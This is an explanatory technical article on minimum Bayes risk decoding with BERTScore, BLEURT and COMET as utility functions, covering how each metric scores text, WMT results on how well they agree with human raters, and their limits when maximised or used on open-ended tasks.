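# BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore as utility functions for choosing among model outputs, and their limits in open-ended tasks

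## Choosing one output by comparing it with the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses one text from several that a language model has produced for the same input. It uses a function to score how well each text matches the others, and keeps the text with the highest average score. The idea comes from statistical decision theory. Researchers used it for parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s, brought it to machine translation in the early 2000s, and have since tried it on summaries, image captions and replies to open-ended instructions.

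BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore are three of the scoring functions now in use, and all are built on neural networks. Their designers meant them for grading a machine's text against a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. MBR decoding instead uses their scores to choose which text the user sees. How well this works depends heavily on the task.

### How a language model produces a text

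A language model is a probability distribution over texts. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It does so one token at a time, as Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, set out:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

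The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The last token marks the end of the text. The outcome space of a prompt is the set of texts the model may produce for it, with their probabilities.

Decoding produces a text from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This takes little compute, but it can miss a very probable continuation that follows a slightly improbable word, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, say four. At each step it extends them all and keeps the four most probable, and at the end it returns the most probable one. It aims to find the most probable text overall but is not guaranteed to.

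Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different texts, and a text twice as probable as another appears about twice as often.

### Why the most probable text need not be the best

According to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) give an example in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. A German sentence reports that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that everyone could see it coming. Beam search returned "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", a literal but wrong translation. A human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably". The model's log-probability was −2.82 for the bad translation and −18.1 for the good one. If those are natural logarithms,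 the model gave the bad translation over four million times the probability of the good one.

Another reason is that a model can spread its probability thinly over many outputs. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained translation models between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On sentences like those in the training data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On test sentences in Sinhala and Nepali, they covered less than 1%, and for most of those sentences all 1,000 samples were different.

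In a distribution that flat, even the most probable text is a rare event. It can be the empty text, because the probability of a good translation is split among thousands of wordings, while an empty output can be written in only one way. Eikema and Aziz cite earlier work which found that the empty string was often the most probable translation, but in their own samples it appeared only about once in 1,000 draws, when it appeared at all.

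These were small translation models, but the problem persists in larger models, at least up to about 8 billion parameters. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether the more probable of 32 answers to the same prompt were more often correct. Across six benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine, coding and instruction-following, the correlations were scattered evenly around zero. Only one mathematics benchmark had a positive average. Across different questions, high-probability answers were often more accurate than low-probability ones. Probability can therefore help in guessing which questions a model can handle, but it is little help in choosing among 32 answers to the same question.

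### The rule

Decision theory provides another way to choose an output. When the true state of the world is unknown, we can assign a utility to each combination of act and possible state, then take the act with the highest expected utility. Here the act is to output a text $h$, and the unknown state is the right answer $r$. The utility function $u(h, r)$ gives the value of $h$ if $r$ is the right answer.

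Ideally the expectation would run over the answers that competent people would give. Freitag and colleagues start from that ideal and make two substitutions. Nobody knows the distribution of human answers, so the model's own distribution takes its place. Nobody can sum over all possible texts either, so an average over $N$ samples takes the place of the sum. What remains is a rule that a computer can run:

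$$\hat{h} = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, y_j), \qquad y_j \sim P(\cdot \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidates, the sampled outputs from which one is to be chosen. The texts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are pseudo-references, which are sampled outputs used in place of human-written references. Usually the same samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. The average estimates a candidate's expected utility, and "arg max" selects the candidate with the highest average. The word "risk" in the name is an older term for expected loss, and minimising a loss is the same as maximising a utility with the sign reversed.

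Suppose a model samples four translations of the German sentence "Der Hund schläft auf dem Sofa", one of which is empty. Let the utility be the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Any text scores 1 against itself.

| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The dog is sleeping on the sofa | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.52 |
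| B: The dog sleeps on the sofa | 0.57 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.49 |
| C: The dog is asleep on the couch | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| D: (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each text occurs only once, so the utility function can rank them but counting can't. The empty text ranks last because it resembles nothing else in the pool. Eikema and Aziz make the same point about their own 1,000 samples. Candidate A ranks first because it shares "sofa" with B and "is" with C.

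### Where the rule comes from

Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, brought the rule to translation from speech recognition. They wanted to tune systems to whichever metric a user cared about, and they built loss functions from word overlap, word error rates and parse trees. Their system listed the 1,000 most probable translations of each Chinese sentence rather than sampling them. It then weighted each by its probability and selected the one closest on average to the rest, which they described as a "consensus translation".

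Kumar and Byrne also showed that the usual practice of searching for the most probable text is a special case of MBR decoding. If the loss is 0 when two translations are identical and 1 otherwise, MBR decoding returns the most probable text. Under this very harsh loss, "good translations receive the same penalty as poor translations".

After neural translation systems arrived, most of the field settled on beam search. Eikema and Aziz revived the rule in 2020, replacing the list of top translations with random samples. They argued that a list of the most probable texts over-represents the odd region of the distribution one wants to avoid, whereas random samples reflect the whole distribution. Sampling also removes the need to weight the texts by probability, since more probable texts turn up more often.

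With only 30 samples per sentence, their version scored higher than beam search on average across the Sinhala and Nepali test sets (26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, an older word-matching metric) and lower on German (34.4 against 37.1). They also used METEOR to select the outputs, which somewhat inflates their version's scores. The results were still respectable for texts drawn at random, and most later work on MBR decoding builds on this version.

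### Majority voting is the same rule

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of MBR decoding that many people have used without knowing it was MBR. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question many times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. A program then extracts the final answers and returns the most frequent one. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

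Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, showed that this is the rule above with a particular utility. Write $a(h)$ for the final answer in output $h$, and let $u(h, y)$ be 1 if $a(h) = a(y)$ and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of $h$ is then

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a(h) = a(y_j)]$$

which is the share of samples that end in the same answer as $h$. If five samples end in 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, each output that ends in 12 has an expected utility of 3/5, and the others have 1/5. Maximising expected utility and taking a majority vote come to the same thing.

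Exact matching works when the answers are short and come from a fixed set. Two good summaries of an article almost never match word for word, so under exact matching each summary would get only its own vote. A similarity metric allows partial votes, so a summary might get 0.8 of a vote from another that it resembles, instead of none. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that voting could be extended to free text if someone could define a good measure of consistency between texts.

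*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) lists COMET and the older word-overlap metric BLEU as frequent choices of utility function for translation, and BERTScore as a common one for summaries and captions.

### How it differs from best-of-N

Best-of-N also draws $N$ samples and returns one of them. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes the usual form, in which a reward model (a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number) scores each sample and the method returns the one with the highest score. Zenn and Geiping instead use the name for the sample with the highest probability under the model that generated it.

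The reward model scores each candidate on its own, so removing half of the candidates would not change the scores of the rest. Under MBR decoding those scores would change, because each one depends on the whole pool, and the same text can win in one pool and lose in another.

This matters most for outliers. Bertsch and colleagues note that an output unlike all the rest may be much better or much worse than the consensus, and MBR decoding gives it a low score either way. Best-of-N can pick the one excellent answer out of 100, if the scorer ranks it highest. But it can also pick one that exploits a flaw in the scorer, and the chance of that rises with more samples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which best-of-N got worse as $N$ grew, for this reason.

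MBR decoding requires up to $N^2$ comparisons, whereas scoring each output alone requires $N$ scores. But MBR decoding needs no judge of absolute quality, only a sensible way to compare two texts. That may be less of an advantage than it sounds. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), who work on tutoring and on reviews of scientific papers, observe in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* that a good $u$ is often hard to define, and that several researchers have switched to scoring each output alone.

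### What the rule takes for granted

MBR decoding assumes that agreement among samples, as the metric measures it, indicates quality, but the formula includes no check of this. If most of a model's samples mistranslate "mit Ansage" as "with announcement", MBR decoding will very likely choose that translation and give it a high score.

We have at least some reason to expect the assumption to hold for mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different wrong answers. This seems plausible for arithmetic slips, but much less so for a misconception the model learned from its training data.

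For free text, the metric becomes another source of error. Freitag and colleagues worried that a metric might behave strangely when the "reference" is itself a poor machine translation, which its designers had not planned for. They also worried that the winning candidate may be an unusual kind of text that the metric was never meant to grade, so its high score would be weak evidence of how a human reader would rate it.

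Whether the assumption holds also depends on the task. In a constrained task, valid outputs resemble one another. For example, every correct translation of the sentence about the dog mentions a dog, a sofa and sleep, whatever the wording. In an open-ended task, valid outputs may differ widely in form or content. Eikema and colleagues give the example of a conversation in which one speaker proposes the mountains for a lab retreat and the other agrees. The first speaker could then offer to make the arrangements or ask what the other person is looking forward to. Both replies are valid, though they have hardly a word in common.

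Samples for the same prompt can differ in what some researchers call latent structure, an unstated choice that shapes an answer. For example, a request to summarise the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* doesn't specify whether the summary should be a single sentence, a paragraph or a list of topics, so the model makes that choice separately in each sample. Samples that share a latent structure form a cluster. When the pool holds several clusters, a good list can score poorly because most of the other samples are paragraphs.

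## How BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET compute a score

All three metrics start with a pretrained neural network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture some of its meaning. BERTScore compares the vectors with a fixed formula. BLEURT and COMET pass them to further layers trained to predict people's ratings of machine-written texts.

### BERTScore

Metrics that count shared words can score a wrong sentence above a correct paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the wrong sentence shares more words with the reference.

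BERTScore compares the meanings of tokens. It uses BERT or a similar network to produce a contextual embedding for each token, which is a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For example, "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

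To score a candidate $h$ against a reference $r$, a program computes this similarity for every pair of tokens, one from each text. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the results. With all vectors $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$ scaled to length 1, the formulas are:

$$P = \frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{h}_i^{\top}\mathbf{r}_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{h}_i^{\top}\mathbf{r}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

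Precision, $P$, is low when the candidate contains content that the reference lacks. Recall, $R$, is low when the candidate omits content from the reference. F1 combines the two and is the usual choice for a single score.

Suppose the candidate has two tokens and the reference has three, with these similarities:

| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
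| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | |

Precision is the mean of the last column, or (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80. Recall is the mean of the bottom row, or (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.70. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.70 / (0.80 + 0.70), or about 0.75.

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, so each token gets its best match even if another token has the same one. In the example, $h_2$ is the best match for both $r_2$ and $r_3$. BLEU is stricter, since each word sequence in the reference can count only once.

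Zhang and colleagues offer two optional refinements. One gives rare words more weight, using minus the logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the word. If $r_1$ had a weight of 3 and the other two tokens a weight of 1 each, recall in the example would rise to (2.7 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.78. MBR decoding has no human references from which to compute the weights, so they should come from a larger collection of texts, not from the samples for a single prompt. Weights computed from those samples would be lowest for the words the samples agree on. Among the four translations of the sentence about the sleeping dog, "dog" occurs in three and would have a weight of about 0.29, while "couch" occurs in one and would have a weight of about 1.39.

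The other refinement makes scores easier to read. Scores can theoretically range from −1 to 1 but fall in a narrower band in practice. Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences per language, took the average score $b$ of these unrelated pairs, and replaced each score $F$ with $(F - b)/(1 - b)$. Unrelated texts then score around 0. If $b$ were 0.5, a score of 0.75 would become 0.5. The same linear rescaling applies to every score, so it never changes which candidate scores highest.

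BERTScore needs no training on human ratings, but its designers used some to choose which layer of the network supplies the vectors. Those ratings came from the 2016 edition of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which collects human ratings of translation systems every year and tests metrics against them.

### BLEURT

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, let a network work out for itself how to compare two texts. BERT takes the reference and the candidate together as one input and returns a vector $\mathbf{v}(r, h)$ for the pair. A final layer turns that vector into a number:

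$$u(h, r) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}(r, h) + c$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$, the constant $c$ and BERT itself to reduce the squared difference between this number and a human rating.

Human ratings are scarce and go out of date. The training set for WMT17 held only 5,360 of them, and a metric trained on the output of 2015 systems may fail to tell the best 2019 systems apart. Sellam and colleagues therefore added a stage of training on artificial data. They made about 6.5 million altered passages from 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by having BERT fill in blanked-out words, translating passages into another language and back, and deleting words at random.

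BERT first learned to predict nine automatically computed signals for each pair of original and altered text. Three are the scores of BLEU, BERTScore and ROUGE, a word-overlap metric common in summarisation. Four measure how probable each text is as a back-translation of the other through French or German. One is a separate classifier's prediction of whether the original entails or contradicts the altered version, and one records whether back-translation produced the alteration. Sellam and colleagues then trained the network on human ratings.

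"BLEURT: Learning Robust Metrics for Text Generation" reports agreement with human rankings as Kendall's tau. For pairs of translations that a person has ranked, tau is the share that the metric ranks the same way minus the share that it ranks the opposite way. On WMT17 translations into English, BLEURT averaged 0.625, or about 81% of pairs in the right order. Without pre-training on synthetic sentence pairs, it averaged 0.598. BERTScore averaged 0.580 and a sentence-level form of BLEU averaged 0.324.

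BLEURT is trained partly to predict BERTScore values, so the two metrics may share some errors. If an output was chosen with BERTScore, a high BLEURT score is therefore weaker evidence of its quality than it seems.

### COMET

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, added the source text, meaning the original sentence that the system had to translate. Their encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on many languages, and it processes the source, the candidate and the reference separately. COMET mixes the encoder's layers into one vector per token and averages these into one vector per text. It then joins six pieces into a single long vector:

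$$\mathbf{x} = [\mathbf{h};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}|]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the vectors number by number. The products and differences indicate where the candidate departs from the source and from the reference. A small network maps $\mathbf{x}$ to a score and is trained to reduce the squared difference between that score and a human judgement. The source vector appears only in comparison with the candidate. Rei and colleagues also tried including it by itself, but this helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those pairs.

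Two COMET models predict different measures of translation quality. One predicts how much editing a translation needs, based on about 173,000 examples from information technology and the life sciences. The other predicts a score computed from the errors that trained annotators marked in 12,000 translations of customer-support chats. In that score, a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error counts ten times as much as a minor one.

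A third version, COMET-RANK, is built differently. Its training data are pairs of translations in which people preferred one to the other, and training moves the better translation closer to both the source and the reference. With $d_s$ and $d_r$ as the candidate's distances from the source and the reference, the score is:

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{2\,d_r\,d_s}{d_r + d_s}}$$

On WMT19 translations from English, COMET-RANK's scores matched raters' judgments more closely than BERTScore's in seven of eight language pairs. For English to German, its Kendall's tau was 0.427, compared with 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.248 for BLEU. Its scores also matched raters' judgments more closely than BLEURT's in five of seven language pairs into English.

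WMT now runs COMET-22 as a standard baseline. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe it as a larger network trained on overall quality ratings from WMT 2017 to 2019 and one further collection of ratings. xCOMET, a more recent related metric, also marks where the errors are.

### What the differences mean for MBR decoding

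| | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input besides the two texts | None | None | Source text |
| Where its idea of "good" comes from | Similarity in a general language network | Altered Wikipedia passages, then human ratings | Human ratings of translations |
| Effect of swapping the two texts | None on F1 | Score may change | Score may change |
| Length limit | 512 tokens per text | 512 tokens for both texts together | 512 tokens per text |
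| Usual range | Narrow band below 1 | Depends on the scale of the ratings | About 0 to 1 |

Access to the source matters most when the samples share an error. If the candidate and every pseudo-reference translate "mit Ansage" as "with announcement", BERTScore cannot detect the mistake because it compares only those translations. COMET also uses the German sentence, so it can in principle lower the score, but it may not.

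None of the three metrics takes the user's instructions into account. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports an experiment that added instructions about audience and purpose to translation prompts. LLM judges (language models that grade outputs) then gave the translations higher scores, but xCOMET scores fell in all five languages, by 0.014 to 0.049. The judges and xCOMET disagreed on 21–50% of cases in conversations and social media posts, but on only about 10% in more formal text. Some good translations scored lower on xCOMET because they were informal, and some of the reference translations were rather formal. Using xCOMET to choose among samples might therefore favor stiffer translations.

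Swapping the texts matters because MBR decoding uses each sample as both candidate and pseudo-reference. With BERTScore, a swap exchanges precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. COMET compares the source only with the text in the candidate's place, so a swap can change the score. For example, if each vector held a single number, with $h = 2$, $r = 1$ and $s = 3$, COMET's combined vector would be (2, 1, 6, 2, 1, 1) before the swap and (1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1) after it.

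BERTScore users can also choose precision or recall alone as the utility, but recall tends to favour long outputs, which have more tokens that might match something in each pseudo-reference. Precision tends to favour short outputs that contain nothing unusual.

The length limits come from the underlying networks. In English, 512 tokens are roughly 350 to 400 words, and standard software cuts off the rest, so two long reports with the same opening could look almost identical to the metric. BLEURT has the tightest limit because both texts must fit into one input. WMT switched from single sentences to longer passages in 2025, and Lavie and colleagues describe several ways teams worked around the limits. One team split each text into sentences, aligned the translation with the source and averaged the sentence scores. Another used a sliding window, and a third trained a COMET-style metric on passages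 made by joining short ones. Sentence alignment suits translation because the output follows the order of the source, but it would be much less natural for two essays that make their points in a different order.

The spacing of the scores matters too, because MBR decoding averages them. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9 and 0.3 against two pseudo-references, and candidate B scores 0.65 against both. MBR decoding picks B, which averages 0.65 against A's 0.60. Now suppose another metric produces the squares of these scores. The individual scores stay in the same order, but A now averages 0.45 and B about 0.42, so MBR decoding picks A. Kendall's tau would be the same for both metrics, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

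### How well the scores agree with human raters

WMT tests how well metrics agree with human raters in two ways. At the system level, it uses a metric's scores to pick the better of two translation systems over a whole test set. At the segment level, it uses them to rank different translations of the same passage, which is much closer to what MBR decoding requires. For most of the translations in 2025, the human raters marked errors and then scored the translation from 0 to 100.

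The 2025 results surprised the organisers. Language models were best at comparing systems, and GPT-4.1 ranked first. On single passages, the top three were simple metrics, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which ranked above COMET-22 and other metrics trained on human ratings. YiSi-1 compares contextual embeddings much as BERTScore does, and chrF counts shared character sequences.

The 2026 results are quite different, with language models now leading at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces figures for eight language pairs from the WMT26 findings by Lavie and colleagues.

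| Scorer | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Passages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |

The two columns for passages are not comparable, because the 2025 figures are shares of pairs that a scorer ordered as the raters did, adjusted for ties, while the 2026 figures are correlations between differences in scores.

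The simple metrics' lead on passages in 2025 was small, with less than two percentage points between YiSi-1 and COMET-22. TASER-Ref, a scorer based on OpenAI's o3 model, reached 0.549, so not all language-model scorers did badly. The organisers ran a control that rates a translation without seeing the source or the reference. It scored 0.494, only about six points below BERTScore, which had a professional human translation for comparison. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the deliberately difficult texts, longer passages and wider range of languages may have contributed to the unusual ranking.

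Better language models probably explain part of the change in 2026, but the test also changed. According to WMT (2026), raters now saw three translations of a passage at once. The references were machine translations that people had corrected, or texts that a program had selected, instead of translations written from scratch. Not every language model beats the older metrics. A scorer built on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.510 on passages in 2026, well below COMET-22.

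For MBR decoding, the quality of the references matters more than the metrics' overall ranking, because every pseudo-reference is machine output. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the human reference was clearly the best translation with pairs in which it ranked in the middle. BERTScore's system-level agreement with raters was 0.148 lower in the second group, while COMET-22's was 0.043 lower. The groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain all of the difference. The result is still a reason to prefer COMET for translation, even though BERTScore did slightly better on passages in 2025.

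However, pseudo-references need not be much worse than human references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the best system ranked above the human reference in each of three language pairs in WMT's 2024 expert evaluations.

BLEURT was not among the baselines in 2025 or on the list planned for 2026, so these results don't show how it compares today. They also cover only translation, so they provide little evidence about open-ended tasks such as conversation.

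### Why agreement does not make a metric safe to maximise

WMT measures how well a metric agrees with human ratings across all the translations that its systems produced. MBR decoding uses the metric to find the single text with the highest score, and a metric can do well at the first task but fail at the second. Suppose a metric puts 99 of 100 candidates in the right order but gives the highest score to the worst one. Only the 99 pairs that include the worst candidate are ordered wrongly, so the metric is right on 98% of the 4,950 pairs but still selects the worst output.

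COMET-RANK has a flaw of this kind. If a translation system copies the source sentence, the distance $d_s$ is 0. The fraction in the formula is then also 0, and the copy gets the maximum score of 1, whatever the reference. In MBR decoding it would score 1 against every pseudo-reference, so a single untranslated copy in the pool would beat all genuine translations. COMET-RANK still agreed with raters better than any other metric in most of the WMT19 tests from English, presumably because few of the translations were copies. COMET-22 uses a trained network in place of this formula, so it does not have this flaw.

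Even a metric without such flaws overstates the gain. Suppose its score is the true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed, and has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Picking the highest score selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. On average, the share of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is the square of the correlation, here 0.25. If the winner scores 4 points above the average candidate, we should expect it to be about 1 point better.

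Averaging over many pseudo-references reduces random errors but not systematic bias. If BERTScore mismatches a few words in one comparison, the other comparisons dilute the mistake. If a metric gives formal wording higher scores, a formal candidate benefits in every comparison, so adding pseudo-references doesn't remove the advantage.

The problem gets worse as models improve. When all candidates are good, they differ little in quality, so the metric's errors account for more of the difference in their scores. *In the Blind* (2026) took the translation that human raters scored highest for each WMT25 passage and tested how well metrics tracked the ratings within this group. The correlation was 0.166 for xCOMET, 0.071 for CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that uses no reference, and 0.495 for MetricX, another trained metric. Across all WMT25 translations, each of the three gave the higher score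 to the translation people preferred in only 56–58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that traditional metrics "completely fail" to rank the WMT25 translations. Its tests cover about 200 documents each for Chinese and Russian, so this may be too harsh a judgment of the metrics in general.

WMT25 also provides direct evidence that optimising for a metric makes it less trustworthy. Developers of some WMT25 systems had used automatic metrics, for example as a training signal. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that might have been developed this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770. Agreement for BERTScore, which few developers optimise for, barely changed, going from 0.770 to 0.764. Removing systems also changes the mix of translations, so optimisation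 may not explain the whole difference, but most of the COMET-style metrics also improved.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that choose their outputs with MBR decoding or similar methods, and says that the official ranking will rely on human raters instead.

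## Drawing the samples and computing the average scores

Once a user has a model and a metric, MBR decoding takes six steps:

1. Sample $N$ candidates from the model.
2. Sample $M$ pseudo-references from the model, or reuse the candidates.
3. Compute $u(h_i, r_j)$ for every candidate and pseudo-reference, and put the scores in a matrix with one row per candidate.
4. If the candidates double as pseudo-references, leave out the diagonal, which holds each text's score against itself.
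5. Average each row.
6. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a model produces four translations of a sentence, and the metric gives the same score whichever text comes first:

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | – | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| Translation 2 | 0.82 | – | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.690 |
| Translation 3 | 0.78 | 0.80 | – | 0.42 | 0.667 |
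| Translation 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | – | 0.423 |

Translation 2 has the highest average, (0.82 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.690. Translation 4 is an outlier, but it lowers the other three averages by similar amounts, so it has little effect on the choice. Without it, those averages would be 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79.

Many published formulas include the diagonal, where each text is scored against itself. With BERTScore this doesn't affect the ranking, because every self-score is 1. The averages above would become 0.750, 0.768, 0.750 and 0.568. With BLEURT and COMET, self-scores can vary from text to text, so including them can change the ranking. In a pool of four, one of the four scores in each average would be a self-score, which doesn't measure agreement among samples. In a pool of 256, the effect is tiny.

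### Ways to draw the samples

Unbiased sampling draws each token from the model's unmodified distribution. The row averages are unbiased estimates of expected utility under the model only if the pseudo-references follow that distribution. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, checked this against accurate estimates from 1,000 unbiased samples. Estimates from beam search outputs were systematically off, as were estimates from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. This argument applies only to the pseudo-references, so candidates can come from any source, as long as some of them are good.

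Unbiased sampling can pick very unlikely tokens too often because there are so many of them. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) gives an example from English–German translation. At one step, all but five of the model's 32,000 tokens had a probability below 0.02, but together these unlikely tokens had a probability of 21.4%, so unbiased sampling would pick one of them about one time in five.

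One remedy is to lower the temperature, $\tau$. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Another remedy is epsilon sampling, which excludes every token whose probability is below a threshold, usually 0.02.

Freitag and colleagues found that a low temperature helps when there are few candidates, presumably because each one then needs to be decent. With a large pool, a higher temperature can pay off, since a few bad samples do little harm. They also had professional translators mark errors in outputs that MBR decoding had chosen from 1,024 samples with BLEURT. Lower scores are better:

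| Method | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR, epsilon sampling | 1.04 | 3.61 | 1.07 | 3.02 |
| MBR, unbiased sampling | 1.16 | 4.12 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| MBR, nucleus sampling | 1.25 | 4.09 | 1.22 | 3.57 |
| Beam search | 1.36 | 4.77 | 1.43 | 3.61 |

The epsilon row uses a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, epsilon sampling got higher BLEURT scores in three of the four directions, but the translators found more errors in all four. Tuning the temperature on BLEURT alone would have led to the worse setting.

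Epsilon sampling suits translation because the source sentence leaves few good options for the next word. A story can continue in many ways, and if 100 next words were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.01, so an epsilon threshold of 0.02 would rule out all of them.

Candidates and pseudo-references can come from different samplers. Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, drew 100 of each for 1,000 sentences and varied the sampling method for each separately. Epsilon sampling gave the best candidates in all four language directions. With those candidates fixed, nucleus sampling at 90% gave the best pseudo-references, but it beat epsilon sampling by only 0.08 to 0.17 points on COMET-22 and unbiased sampling by 0.16 to 0.31 points.

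Unbiased sampling may have done worse here because it follows the model's distribution, which differs from the distribution of human translations. Ohashi and colleagues found that a sampling method tended to work better when the human reference looked less like an outlier among the pseudo-references. They compared only six settings, so this is suggestive at best.

They also tested whether fresh pseudo-references gave better results than reusing the candidates. The scores differed by at most 0.03 points, so using one epsilon-sampled pool for both is a reasonable default for translation and halves the number of samples to generate.

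### How many samples to draw

More pseudo-references make each average more precise. The standard error shrinks with the square root of $M$, so the benefit falls off quickly. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured this for English–German translation with 256 candidates. Each row below uses one metric both to choose the outputs and to grade them:

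| Metric | Without MBR | 4 pseudo-references | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 78.04 | 79.07 | 79.84 | 79.96 |
| BLEURT | 53.76 | 59.19 | 60.92 | 61.12 |
| COMET | 75.11 | 82.34 | 83.08 | 83.12 |
| BLEU | 23.17 | 21.47 | 23.46 | 24.07 |

For the three neural metrics, increasing the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 32 gave 86–95% of the improvement gained by increasing it to 256, compared with 77% for BLEU. With four pseudo-references, choosing by BLEU gave a lower BLEU score than not using MBR decoding.

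A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain an excellent output. Eikema and Aziz found that quality rose steadily from 30 to 405 samples and kept rising with up to 1,005 candidates. Scoring 1,005 candidates against 100 pseudo-references also worked better than scoring 405 against 405, with about 40% fewer metric calls, which suggests that adding candidates helps more than adding pseudo-references.

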